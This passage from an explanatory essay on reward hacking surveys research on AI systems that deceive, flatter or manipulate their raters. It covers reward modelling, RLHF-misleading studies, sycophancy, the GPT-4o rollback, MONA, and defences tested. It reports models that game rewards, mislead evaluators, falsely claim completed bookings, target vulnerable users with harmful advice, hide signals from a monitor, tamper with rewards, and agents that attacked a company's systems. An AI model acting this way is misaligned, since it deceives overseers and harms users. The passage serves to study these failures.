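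Amodei and colleagues argued that such an agent might have an incentive to be open with people. It needs easily obtained feedback that predicts how a careful evaluation would turn out, and people's reactions can't provide this if the agent hides a mess under the rug. This is the closest the paper comes to a solution for deceived teachers. The incentive depends on the careful evaluation being reliable, and it disappears if the robot can also fool the inspector or persuade the owner that dirty pans don't matter. Training could also fail if the robot can tell which evenings will have an inspection and washes the pans only on those.

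The suggested experiments used much simpler settings than an office. Researchers could train an agent to balance a pole on a cart while showing it the reward for only a random 10% of attempts. They could then move on to Atari games, where an agent might learn from a few true rewards and the score on the screen. A harder version would let the agent alter the displayed score without changing the real one. This resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box, except that the agent sometimes sees the true reward.

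### From superintelligence to ordinary bugs

Most of the earlier theory concerned agents capable enough to plan to take over their own reward. In their 2017 work on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was an exception, because it argued that false rewards were also likely to cause problems in much more limited systems. One example Everitt and colleagues gave was an agent that Amodei and Jack Clark had trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent did not need to know anything about its designers to defeat their purpose. It found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high score even though it lost every race.

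Researchers could reproduce failures like this, and the paper proposed doing so in more realistic delusion boxes, such as a physics simulation where an agent could alter the light around it and so distort what it saw. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) published a set of small test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, covering side effects, safe exploration, reward gaming, behaviour when a supervisor is absent, and response to interruption. Their co-authors included Everitt and Orseau, who had proved theorems about idealised agents and were now helping to build tests for trained ones.

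Supporters welcomed the change of tone. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Olah described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and said it was essential to ground concerns in real machine-learning research. A blog review with the same title as the paper, *Concrete problems in AI safety* (2017), said that greater awareness of what might go wrong was valuable in itself. On the LessWrong forum, a commenter in *[LINK] Concrete problems in AI safety* liked that the robot's failures were nothing like the Terminator films, because people might then take them more seriously. The university course notes *Concrete AI Safety Problems* similarly introduce the paper by contrasting it with stories about an AI that kills everyone to make paperclips, which many people consider far-fetched.

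*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) criticizes the original paper as still too far from real deployments. It compares three of the original problems with real cases to find aspects of them that current frameworks don't adequately address. Commenters in the LessWrong thread instead moved away from real deployments and soon began to debate whether anyone could contain a superintelligence inside a sandbox. One cited an argument that strict containment is infeasible, and another replied that designers only need to control what information leaves the system.

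The new framework also made it easier to overlook the difference between a scoring bug and an incentive to control people. A designer who sees the boat circling can change how the game awards points. But if an agent gains by persuading its teacher, changing the scoring program won't help, because the agent is influencing the person who decides what the program should reward. Amodei and colleagues did argue that many hacks have common causes, rather than each being just one designer's mistake, and they expected the problem to grow as agents and their environments became more complex. In the announcement, Olah called the five problems "minor issues today". Reward hacking is no longer minor, since by 2025, as Turner observed, frontier models often found unintended ways to score well.

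### Learning from comparisons

A year later, two of the paper's authors helped turn one of its suggestions into a working method. The suggestion was to train a model that predicts the true reward, then use its predictions when the true reward is unavailable. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this with people's choices between pairs of video clips. Three processes run at the same time:

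1. An agent acts in a game or a simulated robot body, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The person can also call them equal or say that they can't compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices and supplies the rewards for the agent's training.

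The predictor gives a reward to each moment of a clip. If the totals for clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), the probability that the person prefers A is:

- P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) ÷ (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

For totals of 2 and 1, this is about 73%. Training adjusts the predictor to make the choices people made as likely as possible. Christiano and his co-authors also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to about 71%. They trained several predictors, averaged their rewards and usually asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most.

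The method needed little human time. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robotics tasks. On Atari games, agents trained with 5,500 comparisons had mixed results. In less than an hour, a person taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task nobody had written a reward function for. These were small networks in simulated worlds, but companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots on people's choices between answers.

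Christiano and colleagues described their method as an instance of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. But a CIRL robot maximizes what the person wants, while their agent maximizes the predictor's current estimate of that, so the agent gains whenever the estimate is too high.

When Christiano and his co-authors collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned not to lose points in the table-tennis game Pong but never learned to win them, so it played endless rallies. A program that knew the real score had supplied the comparisons, so human error was not the cause. The reward predictor had learned only part of the true reward from early play, and then the agent's behaviour changed. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback during training, because new comparisons correct the weaknesses in the predictor that the agent discovers.

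The Pong result shows a practical drawback of reward pretraining. Continued feedback, the alternative, lets the agent affect what it will be rewarded for. In these experiments, the agent's only contact with people was through the clips, and it was not planning how to change their minds, but it could mislead them without a plan. If hiding a pan looks better than washing it in a two-second clip, people will choose the clip with the hidden pan, the predictor will give hiding a higher reward, and training will make the agent hide pans more often. A simulated robot hand trained on human judgments in 2017 did learn to fool its raters.

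Christiano and colleagues wrote about agents that exploit the reward predictor rather than the human teacher. They cited Bostrom and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the general worry about misaligned objectives, but did not cite Dewey, Hibbard, Armstrong, Ring and Orseau, or Everitt and Hutter.

### Reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), a group of mostly DeepMind researchers, cited the earlier theory when they proposed extending this method to much harder tasks. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, they credited Dewey with the first formal treatment of how to make an agent follow its user's intentions, and called scalable oversight a narrower version of that problem.

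Reward modelling separates learning what to do from learning how to do it. A reward model learns the user's intentions from feedback, and reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn reward from the model. The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The researchers hoped that a good enough reward model would also penalize behaviour such as disabling an off switch or cheating when nobody is watching. They pointed out that a suitable reward function must exist if acceptable behaviour is possible, since a function could give reward for acceptable histories and nothing for others. This does not show that a model can learn such a function from a realistic amount of feedback.

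They divided reward hacking into two kinds:

- Reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function.
- Reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. It might interfere with the user's feedback, the observations the reward model uses, the model's code, or the computer memory that holds the reward.

Leike and colleagues cited Armstrong's paper on motivated value selection when discussing interference with feedback. His argument became part of a practical research plan, but only as one item in a list. They called existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived" and thought that careful software design might prevent it in practice. They considered gaming possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. In an Atari experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a frozen reward model earned more and more reward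 from the model while its real score collapsed.

The distinction matters because designers can reduce gaming by making the reward model more accurate, but tampering calls for better protection of the hardware, the software and the feedback. Deceiving a person can involve either. Suppose a robot clears a worktop by hiding the pans. If the reward model already gives a high score to any bare worktop and the robot hides the pans to get that score, it is gaming the model. If it hides them so that the owner will praise the result and teach the model to value bare worktops, it is tampering with the feedback, although an observer would see the same behaviour.

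Leike and colleagues recommended that users give feedback throughout training, so that they could spot and correct attempts to exploit the reward model. They also proposed agents that plan ahead and judge possible futures with their present reward model, as Dewey's agent does with its utility function. They said such agents have no incentive to change the reward function or the stored reward. But these agents may still avoid a user who would correct their reward function, as the later rocks-and-diamonds example showed.

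The proposal for work that people can't judge unaided is recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate more capable agents. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, a user could have assistants, also trained with reward modelling, summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters. This help could expose work that only looks good, but the user would then depend on the assistants' honesty and competence.

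Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would accumulate from one generation of agents to the next. For instance, if each generation lost 5% of what the user cares about, ten generations would lose about 40%. They raised a related concern about debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue over a question and a person picks the winner. They asked whether people could still judge accurately if the debaters were better than people at persuasion and deception.

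## Do trained systems manipulate the people who judge them?

Trained systems sometimes win approval by misleading or flattering the people who judge them. Researchers have seen this in a simulated robot and in language models, and OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT in 2025 because it flattered its users. There is less evidence that trained systems change what people want, and very little that any of them planned to do so.

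### Deceiving the rater

In 2017, a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who compared short video clips, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains, the raters saw the scene from only one angle, so they couldn't easily judge depth. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp, and never learned the fine movements that real grasping requires.

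The researchers solved this problem by adding visual cues that helped the raters judge depth. But someone had to notice the trick first, which was easy with a robot hand and is harder with a long argument or a complicated program.

Companies now train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a descendant of the same method. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or just more convincing.

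They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the language model LLaMA-2-7B answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote short programs. The researchers tried three training rewards:

- For the reading task, a reward model that imitated people's evaluations of similar arguments.
- For the same task, a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.
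- For programming, a point for passing the two easiest tests of each program. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with an average of only 2.4 simple tests.

They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators saw answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for judging correctly.

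| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a different mix of questions.

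The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it argued for a wrong answer. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed an evaluator's first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not getting careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

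Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the experiment and found serious problems with it. The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (short pieces of text), although the average passage had about 5,000, so 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. In the rerun, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

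Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both it and the general reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign that Llama 3.1 was exploiting the reward model. When they kept Llama 3.1 but removed the passages again, it did little better than guessing but, unlike the original model, did not become less accurate as its reward rose.

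The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. But according to Chandna and colleagues, those judges had other help in checking the arguments. The reading experiment therefore shows what happens when a model has no way to find the right answer and can improve its score only by sounding right. It is weak evidence about normal RLHF, where a model can usually also improve its score by being correct.

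The programming result is better supported, but it has a similar flaw. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment or repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how well this study measures the effect.

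### Flattering the rater

AI researchers use the term sycophancy for telling people what they like to hear. It doesn't fit neatly into the division between signals, beliefs and preferences, because a sycophantic answer can earn a high rating by matching what the person already thinks, without changing anything about them. Ethan Perez and colleagues in 2022 and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in 2023 found that language models tend to confirm users' stated beliefs. Both found some evidence that RLHF contributes, but it was unclear how much came from the text the models had learned from beforehand.

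Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on users' feedback, which is easier to exploit than paid raters' judgments. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down has often just told the model about their problems, opinions and habits. The model knows nothing about paid raters, who usually judge conversations they took no part in.

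The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and rarely behaved badly. It talked with users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely, and the updated model then held the next round of conversations.

In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and gave a thumbs-up if it supported them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them. In another set, users asked political questions that revealed their views, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones. The researchers found similar changes in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

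Real users would not all reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy conversations with two kinds of user. A minority could be won over with harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the highest reward, since encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%.

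Targeted behaviour like this is hard to find by testing. When only 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the trained models scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

Williams and colleagues decided in advance what would please the simulated users, so the results don't show how many real people would reward harmful encouragement. They do show that a system can learn through training to identify such people, even if they are a small group.

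On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that was trained partly on real users' feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete.

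The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse. These were early conclusions, and OpenAI did not separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

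OpenAI's checks before release had failed to stop the update. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but it scored well on standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version also liked it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that had probably helped to cause the problem, and a model that has learned to please users will do well on that measure. OpenAI afterward added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even if user trials went well.

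### Changing what the rater wants

Two of the experiments by Williams and colleagues more closely resemble the kitchen robot that talks its owner out of caring about dirty pans. In the first, a user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, which is ordinary deception. It also sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to make the trip. If the user then decided not to travel, they would have no reason to mind that the booking had failed.

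In the second experiment, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Williams and colleagues simulated users who, if they went ahead, enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers called this setup unrealistic, because trying something like smoking seldom makes people rate a chatbot more highly within a few minutes.

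In both cases the model changed a decision within one conversation. This is a much smaller effect than changing a person's lasting preferences, which was the concern in Carroll and colleagues' model of influenceable reward functions. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where slower persuasion could work, but the training was unstable and produced no more harm than training on shorter conversations.

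A language model could only steer people this way if it were persuasive, and current models are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader. The AI's advantage over each group was:

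| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

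The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could supply. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. A rater with three minutes to check a long answer would also have difficulty noticing false claims.

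The researchers told the AI to persuade people, so these results show that it can, but not that a model would do this on its own to improve its ratings. The AI's effect on opinions had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. They could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. An agent that wanted to lower its owner's standards through conversation would probably have to persuade them repeatedly, which makes persuasion less useful to it than if the change lasted.

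### Fooling the scoring program

Some systems exploit or alter the program that scores them rather than manipulating a person. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a model that had learned to flatter people would go on to more serious cheating. The model occasionally altered its own reward function. The researchers had designed a sequence of flawed rewards to lead the model in that direction and given it a private space for reasoning, so the result shows that such a progression is possible but rare, even with encouragement.

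A much larger incident followed in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have done this mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and that scorer was a program rather than a human teacher.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built three small tasks in which an agent could set up its own high score in advance. The first two used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third used a simple agent on a grid.

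- Writing tests. The model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program that had to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. The model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, so that almost any program could pass by always giving that answer.
- Judging loans. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers had made nationality predict the right decision perfectly, while a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model learned to hide the information in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.
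- Blocking a camera. The grid agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the task ended when a camera saw the box go in. The agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in both. This task is based on an example that Armstrong described in 2015.

All three tricks took more than one step. The early steps earned little or nothing but made a higher score possible later. Similarly, an agent may give up some reward while it takes control of its teacher.

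### Defences that researchers have tested

Williams and colleagues tried two defences against models that exploit user feedback. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, making up to 75% of it. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it made the models look better on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

They then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to check the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from making false claims about bookings, because the checker caught those, to talking users out of travelling, which the checker often missed. Uesato and colleagues' game agents had responded similarly to a tampering detector, by moving the blocks a little at a time.

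Farquhar and colleagues tested a different approach that doesn't require anyone to recognize the bad behaviour. They called it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. It leaves out the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning counts and replaces them with an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: value of an action = reward now + expected later rewards
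- MONA: value of an action = reward now + overseer's approval now

The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand. The overseer must not wait to see how things turn out, because the agent may have falsified the outcome.

As an invented example, suppose the kitchen robot acts in two steps and its owner rates each one. If it washes the pans and then dries them, it gets a 6 for each step. It could instead spend the first step arguing that only the worktop matters, which gets a 3, and then hide the pans, which the persuaded owner rates at 10. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the second plan because its ratings total 13, compared with 12 for the first. MONA trains the robot on each step's own rating, without counting the ratings of later steps. The robot therefore learns to wash the pans in the first step, because washing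 gets a 6 and arguing gets a 3.

In all three of Farquhar and colleagues' tasks, MONA prevented the trick using the same feedback that had produced it under ordinary training. On the programming task, agents trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests but did better on a thorough set the researchers had kept back. On the loan task, they did about as well as possible without using nationality. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, and the ordinary agent's accuracy dropped sharply while the MONA agent's stayed the same.

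Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained with MONA no longer gains by controlling future states and rewards, so it has no reason to prepare a trick for later. But they found that it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present approval. If the owner enjoyed the robot's argument enough to rate it at 7, the robot would learn to argue. MONA therefore doesn't prevent sycophancy, which takes only one reply.

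The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, the researchers used a method related to decoupled approval, in which they passed the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and checked whether the copy's decision was right. The cheating returned when the agent learned to signal the nationality to the copy.

MONA agents also can't discover good plans that people fail to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert observers at first thought it was a mistake, so an overseer would probably have rated it poorly. Because of this drawback, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They presented it as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer judge.

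### Accident or plan?

A system can come to manipulate people in two ways. It may by chance do something that earns approval, and training then makes that behaviour more common. Or it may predict how a person will react and choose an action because of that reaction. The early theory is about agents that do the second, but either process can produce a robot that hides dirty pans, and the ratings will look the same in both cases.

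The robot hand could have learned its behavior without planning it. It only had to drift in front of the camera by chance a few times while raters were watching, and get their approval. GPT-4o could also have become more agreeable without a plan, through small changes that each earned slightly higher ratings. Planning remains possible in both cases, but there is no evidence of it in either.

Wen and colleagues used a probe on their coding model. A probe is a small program that tries to detect a property of a model's answer from the model's internal activity. The same kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did hardly better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. Their model may not have represented its wrong programs as deceptive, or it may have done so in a form the probe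 couldn't recognize.

Williams and colleagues had more evidence, because they could read their model's reasoning. They asked a trained model to think in a private scratchpad before it replied to two versions of the same user, one of whom they had described as easily influenced. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice to that user as being for the user's own good. It was often willing to deceive the user for that purpose, and in rare cases it wrote down an openly harmful motive.

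Williams and colleagues were cautious about treating this as planning, though it looks like it. They hadn't trained the model on any written reasoning, and what it wrote tended to defend whatever behaviour training had rewarded, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. They called this motivated reasoning. Other researchers have shown that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the model may have been using the scratchpad to justify its behaviour rather than to plan it.

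The targeting of vulnerable users doesn't prove manipulation either. Training rewarded harmful encouragement when certain cues were present and punished it when they were absent, so the model could learn when to use it without understanding why those users were easier to please. The model also behaved badly in kinds of conversation it hadn't trained on, so it had learned more than a few fixed phrases, but a general habit of agreeing with people would produce the same behavior.

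The camera experiment provides the clearest evidence, because Farquhar and colleagues could control how far ahead the agent looked. They used value iteration, which works out the best total reward available from every position on the grid. The agent left the camera alone when it counted only the current step, but blocked the camera to score twice when it looked far enough ahead. Planning caused the tampering, but the programmers had written that planning into a very simple agent, and it deceived a camera rather than a person.

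Their language-model experiments fall between these cases. On the loan task, the researchers replaced the model that made the final decision with a frozen copy. Early in training, the hidden signals still worked with the copy, so any reader might have picked up on the tone. Later, the model developed a better code that worked only if both steps used it. The steps were then coordinated, but thousands of rounds of training could have produced that coordination without the model ever predicting the second step while it carried out the first.

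Investigators of real incidents have the same problem. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether an agent took active steps to deceive people, and whether its behaviour came from particular training runs that reinforced it. The researchers would need access to training records as well as records of what the agent did and wrote.

The answer affects which remedies are likely to last. If a habit depends on one weakness in the ratings, correcting that weakness should eventually remove the habit, as the depth cues did for the hand. An agent that plans would look for another weakness. To test for this, researchers could tell a trained model that its raters have changed, for example that they now check every booking, and see whether it switches to a new trick before any further training. Turner's objection doesn't rule out such an agent, because the agent could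 seek people's approval without valuing the reward signal itself.
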